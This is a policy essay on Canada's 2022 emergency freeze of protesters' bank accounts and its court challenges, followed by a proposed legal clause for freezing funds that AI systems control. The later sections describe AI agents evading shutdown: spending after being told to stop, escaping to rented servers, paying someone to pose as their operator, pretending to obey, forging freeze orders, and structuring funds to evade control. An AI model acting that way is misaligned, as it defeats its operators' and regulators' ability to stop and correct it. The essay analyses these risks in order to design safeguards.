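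Under the order, a protester who went home was no longer a designated person, and the bank was supposed to notice and restore the account. But the order gave protesters no procedure for proving they had left and nobody to appeal to. By 22 February the RCMP was telling firms that it no longer believed the people it had named were taking part. The government revoked the declaration the next day, which ended the order. Banks could then reopen any accounts still frozen under their ordinary agreements with customers.

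### The accounts and the sums

The RCMP gave banks information on about 57 people and organisations, which led them to freeze about 257 accounts. Isabelle Jacques, a senior finance official, told a House of Commons committee on 22 February that banks had frozen up to 210 accounts holding about C$7.8 million. The public inquiry later put the figures at about 280 accounts and C$8 million. The count of 280 may include accounts that banks found without the RCMP's help.

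The order was in force for eight days, so no account should have stayed frozen under it for longer than that. The freeze was smaller and shorter than most under IEEPA, but far more people could legally have lost access to their money than did. About 500 trucks and other vehicles were in central Ottawa on the day of the proclamation, and the regulations also covered many people on foot.

### Did the freeze help to end the blockades?

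The government argues that cutting off money persuaded people to leave, which let police clear Ottawa without much violence. A minister or government member told the Commons in March 2022 that the measures had been "targeted, temporary and proportionate", according to openparliament.ca. The protest lost momentum once the RCMP began passing on names. Between 17 and 21 February, police arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles. Officers used horses and pepper spray, but nobody died.

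The freeze probably did little to reopen the border. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge on 13 February, and traffic was moving again at the other two blocked Ontario crossings by 14 February. Coutts reopened on the day the order took effect, after the arrests there. The case that the freeze helped end the protests is stronger for Ottawa, but a very large police operation began there in the same week, and the emergency regulations also let the authorities compel tow-truck operators to help. There is no good way to separate the effects of these measures. The small number of frozen accounts does not show that the freeze had little effect, because a driver might have left after hearing that someone else's account had been frozen.

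Judges were already freezing money under existing law. On 10 February an Ontario court used the Criminal Code to restrain donations the convoy had collected through GiveSendGo, an American crowdfunding site. A week later, in a lawsuit by Ottawa residents, another Ontario judge froze some organisers' assets, including cryptocurrency. These orders covered fewer people, and GiveSendGo denied that a Canadian court had authority over it. But the orders targeted money raised for the blockades, and a judge reviewed the evidence before issuing them.

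### The reporting rules that stayed

Canada's rules against money laundering had not covered crowdfunding platforms or many payment firms. The order also required any of these firms that held a designated person's property to register with FINTRAC, the Canadian counterpart of FinCEN. Such a firm had to report transactions it suspected were connected with money laundering or terrorist financing by that person, as well as large transactions, generally those of C$10,000 or more.

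These duties ended with the emergency but returned a few weeks later. Finance Minister Chrystia Freeland had announced on 14 February that the government would bring in legislation to make them permanent. The Department of Justice Canada also noted that the reports would stop "until a permanent change to the regulations is made". In April 2022 the cabinet amended the regulations under the ordinary anti-money-laundering act. That act already let the cabinet extend the rules to new kinds of business, so Parliament did not need to vote again.

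The permanent rules are broader than the emergency ones. Crowdfunding platforms and the newly covered payment firms must register, identify customers, keep records and report certain transactions, whether or not they have dealt with a protester. A platform's duties are the same whatever it raises money for.

There is a reasonable case for these rules, since crowdfunding moves money quickly across borders and the FATF warned in 2023 that terrorists had used it. But the convoy was poor evidence of that problem, and the government used the emergency to close a regulatory gap that had little to do with it. Barry MacKillop, a deputy director of FINTRAC, told members of Parliament in February 2022 that the donors had given their own money and that it had not funded terrorism or involved money laundering.

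The permanent rules do have one advantage over the emergency order, under which banks reported directly to the police. Canadian police cannot search FINTRAC's database themselves, and FINTRAC may generally give them information only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the information is relevant to money laundering, terrorist financing or a threat to national security. Even so, the Emergencies Act's expiry clause could not stop the cabinet from re-creating part of an expired order under another law that has no end date.

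### What the inquiry and the courts decided

The act requires a public inquiry after every emergency. Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry into the 2022 emergency and reported in February 2023. Civil liberties groups and protesters also went to court.

| Decision | Was the test for an emergency met? | Freezing accounts | Sharing bank data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rouleau inquiry, 2023 | Yes | Justified, but with no proper way to get released | No legal ruling |
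| Federal Court, 2024 | No | Unreasonable seizure | Unreasonable search |
| Federal Court of Appeal, 2026 | No | Not a search or seizure | Unreasonable search |

Rouleau reached his conclusion reluctantly and acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree. He accepted that the cabinet could find a threat even though CSIS had not, because the decision was up to ministers, who had information from other sources. He also recommended removing the CSIS definition from the act. That would let Parliament write a test designed for emergencies, but it could also remove the requirement the government had the most trouble meeting.

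Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that the proclamation was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers, and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed on 16 January 2026. According to the appeal court's summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that there was a threat to national security or a national emergency, or that existing laws were inadequate. Canadian Lawyer's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al* notes that economic disruption at the border was significant but did not amount to serious violence. *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act* (Mach, 2026) reports that the court thought the authorities had lacked police resources rather than legal powers. Just before the proclamation, the head of the RCMP had written in an email that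 police had not yet exhausted the available tools, but she did not get to present that view to ministers at their meeting on 13 February.

The two courts disagreed about whether the freeze itself was a seizure under section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. Mosley thought most people would call it a seizure when the government makes their bank account unavailable. The appeal judges held that section 8 protects privacy and not property, and that stopping a payment does not by itself reveal anything about the customer.

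The judges were much more critical of the reporting duty. Banks had to give the police confidential information that could be evidence of a crime, without a warrant and on the weak standard of "reason to believe". The judges found it "troubling in the extreme" that banks might rely on news and social media. They also objected that the order did not limit what police could do with the information. The Department of Justice Canada had taken the view that the RCMP could keep using the information after the order ended, subject to privacy law and the Charter, but that banks could not use what the government had told them for other purposes.

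The order was unconstitutional partly because it set no purpose limit on the data. The judges suggested that a less intrusive order could have barred police from using the information to investigate or prosecute breaches of the emergency rules, or allowed this only with a court's permission. It could also have required approval before any sharing and given customers a way to challenge it.

The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. The government says the lower courts engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", as reported in CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). This is a serious concern because ministers had to act on incomplete information, but the appeal judges tried to allow for it. They accepted that the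 cabinet could not have known on 15 February that the Coutts blockade was really over, but said it could still have chosen narrower rules, such as limiting the regulations to Ontario and Alberta or exempting peaceful protesters. The parties and interveners have until May 2027 to file their arguments, and the court has not set a hearing date, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

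### Quick political checks and slow legal ones

Part VI of Canada's *Emergencies Act* quickly put the government under political pressure by requiring ministers to ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration. A vote against it in either House would have ended it. An emergency under IEEPA needs no such confirmation. The Commons voted in favour on 21 February. The Senate was still debating when the government revoked the declaration two days later, three weeks before it would have expired. Ministers said the emergency was over, and the streets were clear, but the approaching Senate vote may also have encouraged them to stop early.

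These checks did not help people whose banks had made mistakes. Parliament was voting on the emergency as a whole, not on individual accounts. It set up its review committee only in March, after the accounts had reopened. The first legal challenge, brought by an applicant whose accounts were never frozen, reached the Federal Court on 17 February. The court heard her motion to suspend the measures on 25 February, two days after they had ended.

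Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, two protesters whose accounts had been frozen, did not win in court until January 2024, and the government's appeals have kept the result in doubt since. A hearing within two or three days, before a judge who could release the money, would have helped them far more.

Cornell and Gircys won, but the Federal Court of Appeal did not decide whether the government can freeze an account without giving the owner a hearing. The Canadian Bill of Rights, a federal law of 1960, protects people from losing the enjoyment of their property without "due process of law". The court did not rule on this protection because Cornell and Gircys did not invoke it in the appeal. Another applicant did, but she had no standing because the order had not affected her. The province of Saskatchewan could not raise the issue for Cornell and Gircys because it was an intervener.

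## Drafting a purpose limit for an emergency freeze on AI-controlled funds

Canada's 2022 order named nobody, so banks had to work out whom it covered. Officials trying to freeze funds that an AI system controls would face a related problem, because they might know which account or wallet holds the money but not who, if anyone, is directing it. An emergency power would let them stop transfers from a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet when an AI system can move the money without authorisation. It would not let them take the money or shut down the AI.

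AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, already handle money. The law firm Cahill describes wallets in which a user sets limits and an agent holds, spends and trades stablecoins. These are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Anyone with a wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, can spend what is in it, so an agent with a copy of the key could keep spending after its owner had told it to stop. Agents may also obtain money themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that a Chinese AI agent had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

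Freezing money could help because a runaway system may be hard to shut down. There is no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), and powerful systems run across many computers. A system that rents its own servers has to pay for them, so a freeze might slow it down before anyone finds the machines.

### Existing proposals would stop computers, not payments

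By early December 2026, legislators in Washington and London had proposed several emergency powers over AI, but none of the main proposals would freeze an AI system's funds. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. These incidents include the system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

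Because the order would go to the AI company and not to a bank, it would not stop payments by a copy of the system running elsewhere. If the AI held the only private key, a shutdown could leave the money out of everyone's reach, but the bill requires the company to preserve the model and its activity data, which might include the key.

The bill also lacks several protections that mattered in earlier laws. The Secretary would redefine the covered companies and technology by rule every year, so the power could grow without another vote. Orders would have no expiry date. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The bill does allow a federal appeals court to review the order. It exempts the company's confidential information from freedom-of-information laws but does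 not stop the government from using it for other purposes.

*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes two other American bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards institute write guidelines for tracking AI agents and revoking their access. The AI Emergency Button Act would have required developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, but the Senate blocked it in September. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when this Congress ends.

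Under an amendment that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed to a British cyber security bill, a minister could order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in a catastrophic emergency (UK Parliament, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*). The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and an operator could ask the High Court for compensation if the government stepped in to enforce the rules. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A major vote on the bill was due on 24 November (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

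*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) comes closest to proposing a financial power. It suggests strict identity checks, or proof that a customer is human, at services such as online finance firms. These checks might stop a rogue AI from opening an account, but they would not freeze money it already had. They would also collect identity data from every human customer, and that data would need its own purpose limit.

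Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. Without a specific power, officials may use a general one. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. War on the Rocks reported that the company concluded it had to shut the models down for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June. Lawfare explains that the department can impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and without public consultation. Before 12 June, export controls had applied to AI almost entirely through computer chips.

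### What present powers could reach

Ordinary law covers the simplest cases. A bank can usually hold a payment that its customer did not authorise, and a judge can issue a warrant to seize the proceeds of crime. But a warrant requires evidence of an offence, and it is unclear whether anyone has committed an offence if an AI moved money without any person intending it.

IEEPA would cover some of these funds, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad and a foreign party has an interest in the property. If an American company's AI agent ran out of control on American servers with the company's own money, the case would probably meet neither condition, though it could meet both if a foreign thief were involved. The U.S. Code also lets the President block property during an investigation, so officials who suspected a foreign link could freeze the money before they had proof.

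In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that IEEPA did not allow the Treasury to block the service's immutable smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that nobody can alter (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The court reasoned that property must be "capable of being owned", according to an article on Mondaq. A person can own the coins in a wallet, so the ruling would not obviously protect an AI's money. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) describes the ruling's formal effects as narrow but argues that it slightly weakens the Treasury's legal position on new technologies.

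Stablecoins are the easiest kind of cryptocurrency to freeze because the issuer can usually block individual tokens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new payment systems for AI agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, and that the issuers Circle and Tether already freeze tokens when asked to enforce sanctions.

Under the GENIUS Act of 2025, companies can issue payment stablecoins in the United States only if they are able to seize, freeze or burn tokens, or prevent their transfer, and they must do so when given a "lawful order". Burning destroys a token, and the issuer can then create a replacement in a government wallet, as described in Sphinx's *Stablecoin Compliance Requirements Under the GENIUS Act*, so an order can be used to take money as well as freeze it. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027, but in October 2026 the rules on money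 laundering and sanctions were still to come, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

Under the Treasury's proposed rule, FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), an order must identify the tokens or wallet with "reasonable particularity" (WilmerHale, *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements*, 2026). Some of the rule's duties would extend to transfers between users, as well as dealings with the issuer (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

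The GENIUS Act creates the technical means to freeze tokens, but an agency needs authority from another law for each order. Issuers must also be able to block transactions that violate any federal or state law, so each new offence a legislature creates will add a possible reason for blocking. Issuers can also freeze tokens voluntarily at the government's request, without an order, and another article on Mondaq warns that the holder then loses the court safeguards of an ordinary seizure.

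Nobody can give a similar order for bitcoin in a wallet whose key only the AI has. Allen and colleagues point out that decentralised systems have no operator who could suspend the agent or reverse its payments. The government would have to wait until the money reached an exchange or another firm that could block it.

### A model clause

No legislature has adopted or tested the clause below. Its parts are inferred from how earlier limits held or failed, and the time limits are suggestions. "The Authority" stands for whichever agency has the power to freeze funds.

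1. The Authority may order a firm to stop transfers from an identified account, wallet or set of tokens if it has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system can move the funds, that the system is acting outside its operator's authority, and that the operator cannot stop it in time. The operator is the person who deployed the system, unless that person stole it.
2. The Authority must have evidence for each condition. A suspected crime, economic harm or a threat to national security does not satisfy any of them.
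3. Nobody may use this power, or information obtained through it, except to stop such transfers, return the funds to their owner, or review the order. This binds everyone who receives the information.
4. The Authority must keep the information in a separate system that no other body may copy. It must delete the information 90 days after the order and any related case end.
5. Before making an order, an official must record the evidence. An overseer whom a court appoints, and only a court can remove, must receive the record when the firm receives the order, and may cancel the order immediately.
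6. An order ends after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. Each extension lasts up to 14 days and requires current evidence. Anyone who claims the funds may ask a judge to release them, and the judge must decide within two days.
7. Nobody may confiscate, spend, lend or award the funds while an order is in force. A later law does not change this for funds already frozen unless it expressly says so.
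8. The Authority must compensate anyone harmed by an unlawful order or a breach of part 3. An official who knowingly breaches part 3 commits an offence. A firm is not liable for obeying an order.

Part 1 defines the target by who controls the funds, not by a label such as "terrorist", which the UN left each state to define. Its definition is also narrower than the one in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, where a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a system pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Part 1 still leaves open what counts as acting outside an operator's authority, because losing control over an AI has no settled definition. Whether the operator can stop the system is easier to check, since officials can ask the operator to try.

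Part 2 rules out relying on crime lists in other laws, a practice that helped US banks' information sharing spread to suspected fraud. It also rules out general grounds such as economic harm, which Britain used against an Icelandic bank.

Part 3's ban on other uses works only if part 1 is narrow. IEEPA has a similar ban, but it does little to restrain Presidents because they decide what counts as an emergency. Part 3 also covers information, which the Canadian order did not. If the records showed that a customer had evaded tax, the tax office would need its own evidence and legal process to get them from the bank.

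Separate storage is meant to avoid a problem with US bank reports, where nine agencies hold copies that FinCEN cannot fully monitor. The written record and the overseer come from the SWIFT programme, where outsiders blocked searches for people whose link to terrorism was too weak. A court appoints the overseer because President Trump removed members of the American privacy board, and a freeze would be hardest to check if the official who ordered it could dismiss its reviewer.

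Part 6 makes release the default because Canadian protesters had no way to apply for release and the Iranian emergency has lasted since 1979. The prompt hearing is modeled on the 2019 law on IRS seizures. Automatic release is risky here because an AI could regain the money if officials missed a deadline. But a judge can keep extending the order for as long as the danger lasts, and can release the money to its owner by a route the AI does not control.

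Part 7 requires a separate case about ownership before frozen funds can be forfeited. This prevents a freeze from turning into forfeiture by itself, which Congress made possible when it let terrorism victims collect from frozen assets. Compensation in part 8 gives the Authority a reason to correct mistakes, whereas the IRS only invited people to petition for the return of money it had taken. The firm's immunity is safer than the immunity Canada gave its banks because every order must identify the funds, so the firm never has to decide who is a target.

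### Five test cases

| Case | Should the power cover it? | Does the clause cover it? | Likely attempt to stretch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen AI agent hiding funds | Yes | Yes, if a firm can block the funds | Using the freeze to investigate the thief |
| Fraud gang using AI agents | No | Only if the gang stole the agents | Treating a breach of an AI company's terms as loss of control |
| Protest group's automated treasury | No | No | Treating anonymous members as a missing operator |
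| Foreign AI company | No | Only funds its AI controls without authority | Freezing the company's own money |
| Market crash caused by trading software | Not as such | Only for a program its operator cannot stop | Using losses as proof that a program is out of control |

Suppose a delivery company in Ohio uses an AI agent to pay suppliers. A thief copies the agent and its private keys, and the copy moves $400,000. It spreads $250,000 in stablecoins across 40 wallets, sends $100,000 to an exchange, and turns $50,000 into bitcoin in a wallet of its own. The Authority could order the stablecoin issuer and the exchange to block $350,000, but it could not block the bitcoin until the bitcoin reached a firm. The clause applies even if the thief is secretly directing the copy, because a thief is not the operator. Police would need a warrant to keep the money frozen as bait or to search the records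 for the thief's other accounts.

**The fraud gang.** A gang rents AI agents to pose as investment advisers and move victims' money. The clause does not apply because the agents are doing what the gang wants and the gang can stop them. The victims still deserve help, but officials can use other powers to provide it. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that US regulators are using sanctions aggressively against scam operators and to freeze stolen funds. The gang deployed the agents, so it meets the definition of an operator. This prevents officials from arguing that the agents must be acting without authority because the AI company's terms forbid fraud.

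**The protest group.** A tenants' campaign keeps $60,000 in a shared wallet, and an agent pays legal bills after members vote. Members use false names because they fear their landlords. The clause requires evidence that the agent is acting outside its authority, and anonymity is not evidence of that. The donor list might still tempt officials to claim that nobody is in charge because they cannot identify anyone. The group could respond by having a lawyer show the overseer that members can pause the agent, without giving their names to the Authority. Even if members had deliberately built the treasury so that nobody could stop it, the clause would not apply as long as it paid only what they had approved.

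If a foreign AI company controls its own accounts, the clause does not let a government freeze them because the company's models are dangerous or because it competes with domestic firms. If one of its systems escaped, the Authority could freeze only the funds that system controlled. To freeze the company's own money, officials would have to use laws on foreign threats, such as IEEPA, and accept their conditions. In Britain, the economic ground in the 2001 act might be enough. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), ministers there are already seeking wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

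**The market crash.** Trading programs may all sell at once and cause a crash without any of them exceeding its authority. Halting trading, which stock exchanges can do, is a better response than freezing accounts, because firms with frozen accounts could not pay what they owe, and that would spread the damage. A faulty program that its firm cannot switch off is a harder case. In 2012 a software error cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. If a firm could not stop such a program, the clause could cover the accounts the program was using, but not other sellers' accounts.

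### Objections to the clause

A narrow clause may not cover the emergency that occurs. An AI could do great harm with money its operator had willingly given it, for example by buying materials for a weapon. The clause would not apply, although criminal law and sanctions might. Covering any dangerous use of AI would close this gap, but it would also let officials freeze the money of the fraud gang, the foreign company and perhaps the tenants. A lecture published by LawAI predicts that AI crises will expand presidents' emergency powers, which is a reason to write the limits before a crisis. If an emergency fell outside the clause, the legislature could pass another law quickly, as Britain's did within days of the Supreme Court's ruling on terrorist freezes.

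An AI might also arrange its funds to fall outside the clause. It could hold bitcoin, use a stablecoin with no central issuer, or split its money among wallets faster than officials could identify them. Broader legal grounds would not solve these problems, which come from the technology and from firms in countries that ignore the order. The government would do better to prepare exchanges and issuers to trace linked wallets quickly. Identity checks may also help. Allen and colleagues cite research in which AI models struggled with such checks when trying to copy themselves to outside servers, although newer models may do better.

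More troubling, an AI could pay a person to claim to be its operator. The claim should fail because that person did not deploy the system, but false documents could make it hard to disprove. The overseer could ask the supposed operator to stop the system while officials watched, though this test would not always work because the AI might pretend to obey.

No ordinary statute can stop a legislature from amending the clause later, and elected representatives should be able to correct a bad limit. But they would have to do it openly, because the definitions are in the act and an agency cannot expand them by regulation. Money already frozen stays protected unless the new law says otherwise. An amendment passed in a panic could still remove these protections. A legislature could reduce that danger by making any emergency amendment expire after six months, which would force a second vote once people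 had more information.

The objection about speed is the hardest to answer from past experience. SWIFT's overseers review searches of past payments, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury says the programme they oversee cannot view or stop live ones. Its success does not prove that people can supervise a freeze when money moves in seconds, so the clause lets the order take effect before the overseer reviews it. The official must still record the evidence first, which takes minutes, and an AI could empty a wallet in that time.

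Owners can gain some of that time by setting spending caps for their agents in advance, or by using the automatic circuit breakers that Allen and colleagues describe, which suspend an agent when its spending looks abnormal. Because the owner consents to these measures, they do not require an emergency power. They will not help once an agent has moved money to a wallet without such controls, and some money will be moved that way.

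Removing the overseer would save little time and create a security risk. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) accepts that emergency controls can contain damage but warns that they also give attackers something new to exploit. An AI that could forge freezing orders might block the accounts of the company trying to shut it down. An overseer who received a copy of every order could notice a forged one and cancel it before the company missed a payment.
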